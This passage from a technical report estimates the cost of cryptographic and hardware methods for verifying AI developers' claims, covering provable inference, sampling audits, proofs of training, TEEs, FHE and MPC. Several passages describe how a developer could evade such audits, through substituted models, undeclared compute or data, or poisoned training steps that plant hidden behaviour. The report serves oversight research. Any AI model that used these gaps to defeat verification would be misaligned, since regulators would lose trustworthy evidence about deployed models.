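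The technical post did not name the proof system or give its security settings, so outsiders could not check the company's security claims. When noze reviewed the material on 12 August, nobody outside the company could rerun the tests either. A regulator could use the figure for a rough budget but should not yet accept a proof from this system as evidence.

FlashProve is easier to examine because Anthropic published the code. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a possible tool for checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it proves about 110 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick on one H100. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered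 you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only one other system had produced a proof for Maverick before, and that it needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens.

Part of the speed comes from Maverick's design, because the prover's work grows with the number of weights each token uses, about 17 billion by Pogorelec's count, rather than with the model's full size. The rest comes from how the prover organises its work. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that the prover handles finished requests in batches and loads the weights from main memory one layer at a time, so one GPU is enough. It reached 111 tokens a second with batches of 24 requests, but only 17 with single requests.

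| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Hardware | Size of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 tokens a second | One A100 | Under 0.2 MB |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | 1.4 tokens a second | One server without a GPU | 13–18 MB, as measured by Xia and colleagues |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | One H100 | 4.6–8.3 MB |
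| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 17 billion per token | 110 tokens a second | One H100 | 19 MB |

The models, hardware, text lengths and security settings all differ, so the speeds show only the rough scale of the improvement. Published overheads need the same caution. noze found a paper that reported a proving overhead of about 1,000 times the original computation, although the two timings just before that figure differ by a factor of only 75.

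FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times is measured against a demanding baseline, widely used serving software running the same model on eight H100s. But FlashProve is a prototype, and Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". Each request is limited to 1,024 tokens, including the answer. In the example audit, a 500-token answer would leave about 520 tokens for the user's question and the hidden instructions, and many commercial services have instructions longer than that.

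The software could also contain mistakes. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, along with a slow reference verifier that agreed with the fast one on every test. However, the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

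### The bill for the example audit

Attestable's figure fits the example audit best because it is for a model of the same size. At 53 tokens a second, proving every answer would take about 10,900 H100s running all day, while proving one in a thousand would take about 11.

At FlashProve's speed, proving every answer would take about 5,300 GPUs, and proving one in a thousand would take about five. But the example model probably takes more computation to prove than Maverick, because it uses all 31 billion parameters for every token. If the computation grows in proportion to the parameters used, FlashProve would prove about 60 tokens a second on this model, close to Attestable's figure.

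Both estimates count only the tokens in the answers. A proof also has to cover the question and the hidden instructions, because the model reads them. If they average another 500 tokens, the number of GPUs needed doubles. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7 to 9% to the GPU time the developer uses to run the service, if the sampled requests are of average length.

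Checking proofs takes little computing power. Pogorelec reports that a single processor thread can check a FlashProve proof in 21 seconds. At 100 million answers a day, generating proofs for one in a thousand would produce 100,000 proofs, which 25 threads could check as they arrive. Those proofs would take up about 1.9 terabytes a day, compared with 1,900 terabytes if every answer had a proof.

FlashProve also needs a preparatory step of about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and each commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A developer that proved every answer would use up a commitment in less than four hours. If it proved one answer in a thousand, the commitment would last 160 days. Someone would then have to confirm that the new commitment is to the same weights as the old one.

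How many answers the regulator needs to sample depends on how much cheating it wants to detect. If a fraction f of answers came from the wrong model and the regulator checks k answers at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. At Attestable's speed, one H100 could prove 300 answers of 500 tokens in 47 minutes, so an occasional audit for large-scale model substitution would take very little computing time.

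The regulator has to check more answers when cheating is rarer. For a 95% chance of detection, it needs to check about 3/f answers, where f is the fraction that are wrong. That is 3,000 answers if one in a thousand is wrong and 3 million if one in a million is. In the example audit, one in a million is 100 answers a day. Checking 100,000 answers a day would have a 10% chance of catching one of them each day, and would take a month to reach 95%. Sampling works well against a developer that saves money by serving a cheaper model to many users, but poorly against one that gives different answers to a few chosen people.

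The formula assumes that the developer cannot predict which answers the regulator will pick. One way to ensure this is to have the developer commit to each day's log of questions and answers before the regulator draws its sample. The regulator must also count a refusal to prove an answer as a failure. Finally, it must send some questions of its own through the public service and check that the log contains the answers it received, because otherwise the developer could log answers from the evaluated model while sending users different answers.

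### Cheaper checks

Several other methods need much less computation than a full proof. Most provide less certainty, and nearly all require someone other than the developer to have the weights or see part of them. Sharing the weights is no problem for models whose weights are already public, but it is a serious drawback in the example audit.

Activation fingerprints are among the simplest methods. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) has the provider record small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations as it writes. Another company with the same model can later repeat the calculation with a fraction of the original computation and compare fingerprints to detect a changed model or prompt. Xia and colleagues class the guarantee as statistical. Matching fingerprints show that the calculation was probably close to the expected one, but no mathematical argument rules out a clever forgery.

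*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) keeps the commitment but replaces most of the proof with random checks. The provider uses a Merkle tree to commit to every neuron's output. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer and asks the provider to open its value and the values of all the neurons that feed into it. The verifier then recomputes the chosen neuron's value from the correct weights, picks one of the input neurons at random, and repeats the check layer by layer back to the user's question.

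The first approach was to check single neurons anywhere in the network. It failed because a substituted model often differed noticeably only in the later layers, so it would usually pass a check in an early layer. Checking a path from the answer back to the question always includes the later layers, and the path ends at an input that the provider cannot change.

Anchuri and colleagues' method reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it caught every model that behaved very differently from the right one. Three kinds of deliberate forgery also failed. But these tests cover only the attacks the researchers tried, whereas a full proof protects against any attack that doesn't break the underlying cryptography. Their formal guarantee covers only substitute models that behave substantially differently, so a slightly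 altered version might pass.

The method also reveals the weights and internal values along each path. In the example audit, the verifier would gradually collect pieces of the secret model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding zero-knowledge techniques to prevent this, which would require some extra computation.

Pal and colleagues start from private inference, in which the provider uses tools such as MPC or FHE to run the model on a question it cannot read. The user hides a few extra tokens at random positions in the question and arranges the computation so that they do not affect the real answer. The user also has a list, prepared by a trusted party, of the scores the right model gives for these tokens. If the returned scores match the list, the provider probably used the right model.

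The scores are very distinctive. On Pal and colleagues' scale, running the same model under different conditions on a GPU changed them by at most 11, while one more training step changed them by at least 471. With three tokens hidden in a 100-token question, a provider has about a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing all their positions.

A provider can still pass the check after doing only part of the work. If it skips one token of that question at random, it has a 97% chance of processing all three hidden tokens and passing. Skipping one token saves almost no computation, but the provider can skip more if it accepts a higher risk of failing. If it skips half of them, it still passes about one time in eight.

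In February 2026, Pal and colleagues reported that one version of their method was about 15 times faster than zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model, though FlashProve may since have removed most of that advantage. Their method makes most sense for users who already use private inference, because the check then adds very little overhead. They analyse only models with public weights. In the example audit, the evaluators could prepare the list of scores while they have access to the weights, but someone would have to work out whether the method is still secure in that setting.

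In refereed re-execution, two companies run the same model on the same question, and a referee steps in only if their answers differ. Each company commits to its full list of intermediate results. The referee asks both for the result halfway through. If those results match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the range until a single step remains, then recomputes that step. A computation of 10^13 steps takes only about 44 halvings. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol of this kind for neural networks.

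This method takes roughly as much computing as running the model twice, far less than the 70-fold overhead of a full proof, and the result is exact as long as one of the two companies is honest. The two runs must match to the last bit, so both companies have to control the rounding differences that make floating-point results vary. For the example audit, the harder problem is finding a second company. It would need the secret weights and enough independence from the developer that the two would not agree on a false answer.

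## What it costs to prove how a model was trained

Claim (b) in the example audit concerns the training procedure and the amount of computation that the developer declared. A 2025 estimate is that proving every operation in a large run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. A design from June 2026 would reduce the extra cost to an estimated 2 to 10%. The developer would commit to the whole run as it happens, then prove only the parts that an auditor picks at random. Nobody has built a complete version yet.

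### Why training is harder to prove than answering

A toy model with one weight shows what happens in a training step. In the forward pass, the same computation a model does when it answers a question, the model multiplies its weight of 3 by the input of 2 to get 6. The right answer is 5, so the error is 1. In the backward pass, the program works out how to reduce the error. It multiplies the error by the input to get 2, the gradient for this weight. It also multiplies the error by the weight to get 3, which it passes back so that the previous layer can adjust its own weights. Finally, it subtracts a small fraction of the gradient, here one tenth, from the weight, which becomes 2.8.

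Each multiplication in the forward pass therefore leads to two more in the backward pass. This is why the Commission's formula for training compute has a factor of 6. For each parameter and token, the forward pass takes two operations (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass takes four. A proof of training has to cover all six operations, as well as the weight updates. Most developers use an update rule that keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight, so the proof has to cover those averages too.

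Each training step also produces new weights, whereas a company that proves answers can commit to its weights once and reuse the commitment for millions of requests. If a step processes 16 million tokens, the 45 trillion tokens declared in the example audit take about 2.8 million steps, and the proof must show that each step started from the weights the last one produced. A large run is spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, and the proof must also account for those exchanges.

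### Replaying training from snapshots

The first proposals avoided cryptographic proofs of the computation. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. The verifier loads one snapshot, repeats the training up to the next and checks that the weights come out nearly the same. The check has to allow for small rounding differences, which a dishonest developer can try to exploit. The verifier also needs the weights and the data, which the developer in the example audit wants to keep secret.

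Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a plan for governments based on a variant of this idea. Software on AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chips' memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later. Developers would keep enough records of each training run to show inspectors how it produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody could train a model on a large stockpile unknown to inspectors.

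*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. Training steps must run in order, but once training has finished, the prover knows all the intermediate values and can prove many layers and steps together. The system worked for image-recognition models with tens of millions of parameters, about a thousand times fewer than the model in the example audit.

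### The price of one fine-tuning step

For language models, researchers began with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computation. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with 16.8 million weights, the extra matrices might measure 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, with about 131,000 weights in total. Because only these weights change, the prover can reuse its commitment to the original ones.

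Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *zkLoRA*, later renamed VeriLoRA, the first system that proves such a step for large language models. It uses sumchecks for matrix products and lookups for most other operations, and it hides both the weights and the training data. On one A100, proving a step on a single training sample took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the intermediate values took longer, 156 and 554 seconds respectively. Checking a proof took less than four seconds.

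Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, tested it again in November 2026 and found that proving time depends heavily on text length. For a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took 38 seconds with 64 tokens and 253 seconds with 2,048. For a 13-billion-parameter model, it took 45 to 327 seconds. Checking a proof took 12 to 47 seconds, much longer than in the original tests.

According to Xia and colleagues, proving a step on the 7-billion-parameter model took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running it normally. These ratios may be too high. The largest implies that the normal step took 23 milliseconds, but an A100 at its peak speed would need about 90 milliseconds for the forward pass alone. The normal run may have covered only one of the model's 32 layers. If the proof covered all of them, the true ratio is at most about 1,400, which fits the "three orders of magnitude"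 reported elsewhere in the paper. If the proof also covered only one layer, the ratio could be right, but proving a step for the whole model would take about 32 times as long as reported.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) extends the proof to the choice of data. The proof fails if the developer skips or reorders updates, changes a setting, or uses a sample that the declared policy excludes. Xia and colleagues list a reported time of 17 to 31 seconds a step on two to four GPUs but not the size of the model, so the figure is hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

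Even a 1,000-fold overhead would rule out proving a full run. The run in the example audit took 4.7 million chip-hours, or $9.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Proving all of it would take 4.7 billion chip-hours, or 33 years on 16,384 GPUs.

The best-known estimate of the overhead for a full run is much higher, at about 500,000 times. It comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) by Baker and colleagues, as reported by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. At that rate, proving the $9.4 million example run would cost $4.7 trillion. For training, nobody has matched FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times, and even that would add $660 million to $890 million to the cost of the run.

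Baker and colleagues also expected such proofs to reveal the model's architecture. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that the public program for making or checking a proof normally contains the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

### Commit first, prove later

Committing to a computation takes much less computing than proving it. A developer can therefore commit to its intermediate results as it trains and prove only the parts that an auditor later selects, an approach that Xia and colleagues call "commit first, prove later". An early system called VeriML did this for very simple models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have worked out a six-stage design for pretraining, the first and usually the largest phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

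1. Before training, the developer writes a machine-readable description of one complete training step, including the layers, the number formats, the order of additions and the seed that shuffles the data. It hashes this description together with commitments to the dataset and the starting weights, and publishes the result. The description stays private, which protects the architecture.
2. The auditor picks random samples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one full training step on them and proves that the step followed the description. Without this test, the description might have nothing to do with what the chips actually run.
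3. During training, the developer hashes six sets of values in every layer at every step, including the layer's input and output. It publishes the hashes in a chain, so it cannot change an earlier one without changing everything after it.
4. A device owned by the auditor hashes the traffic between the machines. Otherwise, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. A version that is easier to install uses network cards that attest to their own software, but it gives weaker protection.
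5. When training ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain. Only then does it reveal a random seed that it had committed to before training began. The seed determines which steps, layers and values the developer has to prove.
6. The developer loads the stored weights for each selected step and runs it again. It then proves that the selected values match the published hashes and follow correctly from their inputs. For values that crossed the network, it also proves that they match the auditor's record.

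The last stage is computationally feasible because the proof covers only some of the values in each matrix and recomputes only the sums that produce them. If 1% of the values in a matrix are false, a random sample of 4,605 values has about a 10^-20 chance of missing all the false ones.

The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic that the chips performed, including the rounding. It splits each number into a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, which it can treat as whole numbers. Each multiply-and-add step then takes about 90 equations. Sumcheck would need far fewer equations, but it does not work here because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions.

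### What the design would cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for a run like that of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,384 H100s. They assume a training budget of $100 million.

| Item | Share of the training budget | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Making the run exactly reproducible | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
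| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for software that still needs optimising |
| Storing the weights from 100 steps (81 terabytes) | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proving the first step, on a small batch | Under 0.01% | Estimate |
| Proving the selected parts of the run | About 0.33% | Estimate |
| Total | About 2–10% | Mostly the cost of reproducibility |

The run has to be exactly reproducible, or the rerun values will not match the published hashes. This requires GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, which slows them down. In the tests, a training step went from 532 to 540 milliseconds on texts of 2,048 tokens and from 1,130 to 1,222 milliseconds on texts of 8,192 tokens. Most of the delay came from the backward pass through attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others.

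This measurement covers only one way of dividing the work among chips. Large runs usually also split individual matrix products between the chips inside a machine. The fixed-order settings now available for this kind of splitting reduce the speed of communication between those chips by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that custom software could avoid most of this loss and that the effect on the whole run may be small, but they have tested neither idea. The largest item in the table comes from a model 58 times smaller than the one they are making the estimate for, with the work divided in a simpler way.

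The hashing figure is also optimistic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead of a less optimised version at 1.6 to 3.3%, which would raise the top of the total range to about 12%.

Storage is cheap only if the developer can delete old weights. One copy of a model with 405 billion parameters takes 810 gigabytes, so 100 copies take 81 terabytes, but keeping a copy from every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81,000 terabytes. The developer could keep occasional snapshots and recreate the steps in between, but this works only if the run is exactly reproducible. Or the auditor could check each stretch of training before the developer deletes the weights from it, using a new secret seed each time. Either way, the auditor has to count missing data as a failure.

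The 0.33% for proofs, about $326,000, pays for a mixture of checks, including 10,000 of single operations but only ten of full steps, because proving a full step takes about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and costs $14,000. Checking 500 to 1,000 full steps to guard against any kind of cheating would cost $7 million to $14 million, bringing the total overhead to about 9 to 24%.

Full-step proofs could cost even more in practice. The $14,000 figure assumes a step of 2,048 tokens, but steps in large runs process millions. Some of the sums used to compute each weight update have one term per token, so they would be much longer.

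### What the design does not yet cover

The most uncertain part is the proof of the backward pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has produced one in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, even for a language model with a million parameters. If it turned out to be impossible, they say, they would have to redesign the protocol. They list 13 open problems and estimate that a working prototype would take about three years. In April 2026, Ansari ranked cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 hardware-related ways to govern AI.

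The design covers only pretraining of dense models in a single data centre. It excludes mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include many leading models. It also excludes reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. The auditor's device cannot monitor traffic between chips inside the same machine.

Faulty chips occasionally produce a wrong number without any warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. These errors could make an honest developer fail a check, or let a dishonest one blame deliberate changes on faulty hardware.

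### Re-running samples in protected hardware

An auditor willing to trust a TEE can have it rerun the selected parts instead of requiring a zero-knowledge proof. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a system, AFTUNE, for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see.

AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, such as four layers over eight steps. The company stores the values at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks at random, and a TEE on the company's premises reruns them and compares the results. Each block starts from the values its neighbours ended with, so any false result must produce an error in at least one block. The TEE only needs enough memory for one block at a time. Training even a small image model entirely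 inside a TEE took 31 times as long as normal.

AFTUNE increased training time by 11 to 36% for two language models and by up to 83% for image models. Larger blocks need fewer hashes, so they add less time. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on 2,048 samples took 115 seconds without AFTUNE, 128 with the largest blocks and 147 with the smallest.

The TEE accepts small rounding differences, so AFTUNE does not need exact reproducibility unless the company wants to save storage by keeping fewer snapshots. This tolerance seems safe for training because the harmful weight changes that Jin and colleagues tried were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences.

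Detection depends on how many blocks the cheating affects. Jin and colleagues calculated that, for an 8-billion-parameter model, checking 5% of the blocks has an 87% chance of catching a company that skips a quarter of the steps. If the company changes 10% of the weights at just one step, checking half the blocks has only a 50% chance. Detection also improves when checks target the type of block where the cheating would occur. If 10% of the training data is poisoned, checking 20% of all blocks catches it 36% of the time, while checking 10% of the blocks that read in data catches it 98% of the time.

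AFTUNE stores too much data to be practical for pretraining. With the 14-billion-parameter model, it needed at least 179 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 samples. At that rate, the 45 trillion tokens in the example audit would require about 480,000 terabytes if they were split into samples of 8,192 tokens.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes checking the training while it runs instead. The TEE keeps the official copy of the weights while an ordinary GPU does most of the computation. At each step, the TEE uses hidden random numbers to decide whether to recompute the result, and it stops the training if the GPU's result differs too much from its own. The TEE is much slower than the GPU, so it can check only a few steps.

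### Why the estimates are so far apart

The estimates of 500,000 times and 2 to 10% are for different guarantees. The figures from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues show how much each kind of sampling saves. Proving every multiplication in one training step of the 405-billion-parameter model would take about 5.5 × 10^18 equations. If a GPU can prove a million equations a second and costs $2 an hour, as they assume, proving 100,000 such steps would cost about 3 million times the training budget, which is more than Baker and colleagues estimated.

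If the proof covers only a sample of the values in each step, the number of equations falls to 2.6 × 10^13. Proving all 100,000 steps this way would cost about 14 times the training budget. Sampling the steps as well reduces the cost to the 0.33% in the table.

A complete proof would reveal even a single false multiplication, but checking only a sample of steps can miss it. If the auditor thoroughly checks 1,000 of the 100,000 steps, a developer that cheats in only one step has a 99% chance of escaping detection.

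One false training step would do little to help a developer hide extra computation, which takes many steps, but it could matter a great deal if someone wants to plant a hidden behaviour in the model. Jin and colleagues cite an attack on fine-tuning that used 1,401 poisoned samples. At 8,192 tokens each, these samples would fit into a single 16-million-token step of the example run.

### Checking the training run in the example audit

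Claim (b) covers both the amount of computation and the procedure, and checking the amount takes much less computing. The developer declared 45 trillion tokens and would cross the legal threshold at about 54 trillion. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer commits to a maximum number of operations before training. The proofs calculate the operations in each step from the private description and keep a running total, which must stay below the maximum. The regulator no longer needs the developer's figure for how busy its chips were.

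A developer could try to hide extra computation by training a larger model than it declared, but a single check could reveal that the weights do not fit the committed description. The developer could also run extra steps, but the auditor's device would record more exchanges between machines than the published chain allows for.

A developer could also train on undeclared data. If it trained on 54 trillion tokens but committed to only 45 trillion, the commitment would omit one-sixth of the training data. The chance that k random checks would all miss the undeclared data is (5/6)^k, so 17 checks would have a 95% chance of catching the developer and 26 would have a 99% chance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only the amount of computation would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for their much larger model. The developer would still have to pay for slower training. A slowdown of 2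 to 10% would cost $190,000 to $940,000 for the example run.

The developer could still leave some computation out of the count by first training the model in secret and then committing to the result as its "starting weights". To prevent this, the regulator could require the developer to generate the starting weights from a public random seed with a published program, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not yet worked out the details.

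Another gap is that the proofs cover only training steps, while the Commission also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data. The declared run is about 1.6 × 10^24 operations below the threshold. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, a 31-billion-parameter model could generate 26 trillion tokens of training text with that much computation.

The regulator also has to know that the proved run produced the deployed model. If pretraining were the only phase, the final weights in the chain would have to match the commitment that the evaluators signed for claim (a). If the developer then used reinforcement learning, the weights would change again, and the regulator would have to trust the developer's account of that phase. A proof of the declared run would not reveal a separate run on chips the regulator did not know about, so Shavit's plan also included monitoring the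 chip supply.

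## What it costs to compute on encrypted data or inside protected hardware

In claim (c) of the example audit, a tester wants to put confidential questions to a model whose weights the developer will not release. FHE, MPC and TEEs can each keep the questions secret from the developer and the weights secret from the tester. With FHE, a model about a quarter the size of the one in the example audit takes 30 to 90 seconds to write one token. MPC can be faster, but it needs two independent operators with a fast connection between them. A TEE should run the test at close to normal speed on a single GPU, but the tester has to trust the chip's manufacturer and everyone with physical access to the machine.

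### Why encrypted numbers need refreshing

Most recent systems for language models use CKKS, a form of FHE named after its four inventors. It hides a number by adding a mask that only the key holder can remove, plus a small random error. Without the error, anyone with enough encrypted numbers could work out the key by ordinary algebra. But the error grows as the server computes.

A simplified example, which ignores the mask, shows how fast the error grows. Suppose the scheme stores every number multiplied by 100, so that small errors affect only the last digits. It might store 3 as 302 and 4 as 403. Their sum is 705, which still rounds to 7 after dividing by 100. Their product is 121,706, or about 1,217 after dividing by 100 to restore the scale. That still rounds to 12, but the error has grown from 2 and 3 to 17. Squaring this result and restoring the scale again gives about 14,812, which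 rounds to 148 instead of 144.

Real schemes use a much larger scale, so the error stays small for longer. But the server stores encrypted numbers modulo a very large number, and the division after each multiplication reduces that modulus. Cryptographers measure the remaining modulus in levels, and each multiplication uses one. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) works with 13 levels, far fewer than a language model needs.

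When the levels run out, the server has to refresh the number, an operation called bootstrapping. The server doesn't have the key it would need to decrypt the number and encrypt it again, so it uses special keys from the tester to carry out the equivalent of decryption while everything stays encrypted. The result is the same number with a new supply of levels. In Yu and colleagues' set-up, restoring 13 levels takes 15 multiplications in a row.

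*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one refresh took 18.8 milliseconds on an H100. Using eight H100s only reduced this to 11.5 milliseconds, because they spent much of the time exchanging data. A model needs many refreshes. When Yu and colleagues timed one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, refreshing took 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds.

### Why non-linear layers are hard

CKKS can only add and multiply, so engineers have to replace the exponentials, divisions and square roots in a language model with polynomials. A polynomial is accurate only within a limited range. For example,

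e^x ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24

gives 2.708 at x = 1, where the true value is 2.718. At x = −6 it gives 31, and the true value is 0.0025. One remedy is to divide the input by 8, apply the polynomial and square the result three times, which gives 0.0026. But each squaring uses another level.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, explain that a wider range requires a polynomial of higher degree, which takes more multiplications. The problem is worse in language models because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, reduce these outliers by rotating the model's internal coordinates to spread one large value over many positions. For instance, a rotation can turn the list (0, 0, 0, 8) into (4, −4, −4, 4), which halves the range the polynomial has to cover.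 They also put a few extra tokens before the text to absorb some of the extreme values.

The non-linear functions slow the computation mostly indirectly, by using up levels and forcing refreshes. Fan and colleagues timed one layer of an older design, and these functions took only 5.3 of the 59.2 seconds. Matrix products took 44.8 seconds, most of it spent converting the weights into a form that the program could multiply with encrypted data. A better data layout made Fan and colleagues' system 4.5 times faster than the older one on the same GPU.

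The limited range is a particular problem for safety testing. Fan and colleagues choose their ranges by running the model on ordinary text from Wikipedia and the web and adding a 20% margin, but they note that this does not guarantee that every input will stay within range. Testers looking for dangerous behaviour often ask strange questions on purpose. Those questions seem the most likely to push a value out of range and produce nonsense, so the test could lose the questions that matter most. On ordinary benchmarks the approximation does little harm. Yu and colleagues found that an approximated Llama 3 model scored 71.6% on a paraphrase test, compared with 71.3% for the original.

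### How long encrypted answers take

Published timings often cover only the model's first pass, which processes the question, and omit the later passes that generate the answer.

| System | Model and hardware | Reading a question with 128 encrypted tokens | Writing each further token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues (January 2026) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters; eight RTX 4090s | 85 seconds, with up to 3,968 unencrypted tokens before the question | 33 seconds |
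| Yu and colleagues (February 2026) | Llama 3, 8 billion; one A100 | Not comparable | 97 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues (September 2026) | Llama 3, 8 billion; one H100 | 366 seconds | Not reported |
| You and colleagues (November 2026) | Llama 3, 8 billion; one H100 | 94.5 seconds | Not reported |
| You and colleagues (November 2026) | Llama 3, 8 billion; eight H100s | 25.3 seconds | Not reported |

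Park and colleagues and Yu and colleagues estimated their figures by timing one of the model's 32 layers, or parts of one, and multiplying. Slides from a later talk by Park and colleagues list one second between tokens on eight RTX 5090s, which would be a huge improvement. But that may be the time for a single layer, since their paper reports about one second per layer.

Reading a question has become much faster. Park and colleagues cite an earlier system that took 295 seconds for 128 tokens on eight H100s, almost 12 times as long as the November result. Even so, *SoK*, a 2026 survey of encrypted language models by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (not the AI Act survey of the same title), puts the gap between encrypted and normal running at roughly four orders of magnitude. Writing one token normally takes roughly as long as an A100 needs to read the 16 gigabytes of weights in an 8-billion-parameter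 model, which is about 8 milliseconds. The 97 seconds reported by Yu and colleagues is about 12,000 times as long, which fits the survey's estimate.

Al Badawi and colleagues also found that only 20% of the systems they surveyed run a standard model without changes and keep the whole question encrypted. Changing the model defeats the purpose of an audit, but leaving part of the text unencrypted may do no harm. Park and colleagues designed their system for a long public text followed by a short private one. In claim (c), the developer's hidden instructions come before the tester's question, and the developer already knows them, so only the question needs encryption.

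To write a long answer, the model needs a token chosen after each pass, but the server has only encrypted scores for the possible next tokens. The tester could decrypt the scores, choose a token and send it back encrypted. But each list of scores is the product of the model's last layer and a list of internal values (4,096 of them in Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version), so someone who collected several thousand lists could work out much about that layer's weights. The server could instead choose the token under encryption, which keeps the scores hidden but requires many encrypted comparisons. Park and colleagues did not include this step in their timings.

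### What FHE would cost in the example audit

Suppose the tester has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each needing only one token from the model, and computing time grows in proportion to the number of parameters. At the speed that You and colleagues measured, each question would take about six minutes on one H100. The whole test would take just over four days and cost about $200 at $2 per chip-hour. With eight H100s, the test would finish sooner if each GPU worked on its own question, because eight GPUs sharing one question finish it only 3.7 times as fast as a single GPU.

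At the speed estimated by Yu and colleagues, a written answer of 500 tokens would take about 52 hours. A thousand such answers would take six years on one GPU or 52 hours on a thousand GPUs, and would cost about $104,000 either way. These estimates are optimistic, because even the smaller model's converted weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, more than an A100 can hold.

The tester would also need evidence that the developer used the right weights. Fully proving the encrypted computation would add a second large overhead. An option that needs less computation adapts a method from Pal and colleagues, who hide tokens with known scores inside an encrypted question. The tester could mix in complete questions for which the evaluators had already recorded the tested model's scores. The developer cannot tell these from the rest, so the tester would probably detect a different model. The known questions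 should include dangerous ones. Otherwise the developer could use a copy that differs from the evaluated model only in refusing dangerous requests, and harmless questions might not reveal the switch.

### Sharing the computation between two servers

In MPC, two servers can run the model together, each holding a random-looking share of every secret number. For example, if the tester's question contains the number 7 and the arithmetic is modulo 100, the tester can split 7 into 58 and 49, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. The developer splits a model weight of 3 into 91 and 12 in the same way. Server A receives 58 and 91, and server B receives 49 and 12.

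The servers can add such numbers without exchanging messages, but they cannot multiply 7 by 3 that way. Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, describe the standard solution:

1. Beforehand, a dealer that both sides trust picks two random numbers, say 13 and 6, multiplies them to get 78, and splits all three numbers between the servers.
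2. The servers exchange messages to reveal the differences 7 − 13 = −6 and 3 − 6 = −3. These give nothing away, because nobody but the dealer knows 13 and 6.
3. Each server computes its share of 78 + (−6) × 6 + (−3) × 13 + (−6) × (−3), using the public differences and its own shares of 13, 6 and 78. The shares add up to 21.

The servers can combine all the multiplications in a matrix product into one exchange. If the weights are public, the servers need no exchange, because each can multiply its own shares by the weights. This shortcut does not work for claim (c). With 64-bit numbers, the masked weights of the example model would fill 248 gigabytes and take 33 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The servers can reuse the masked weights for later questions.

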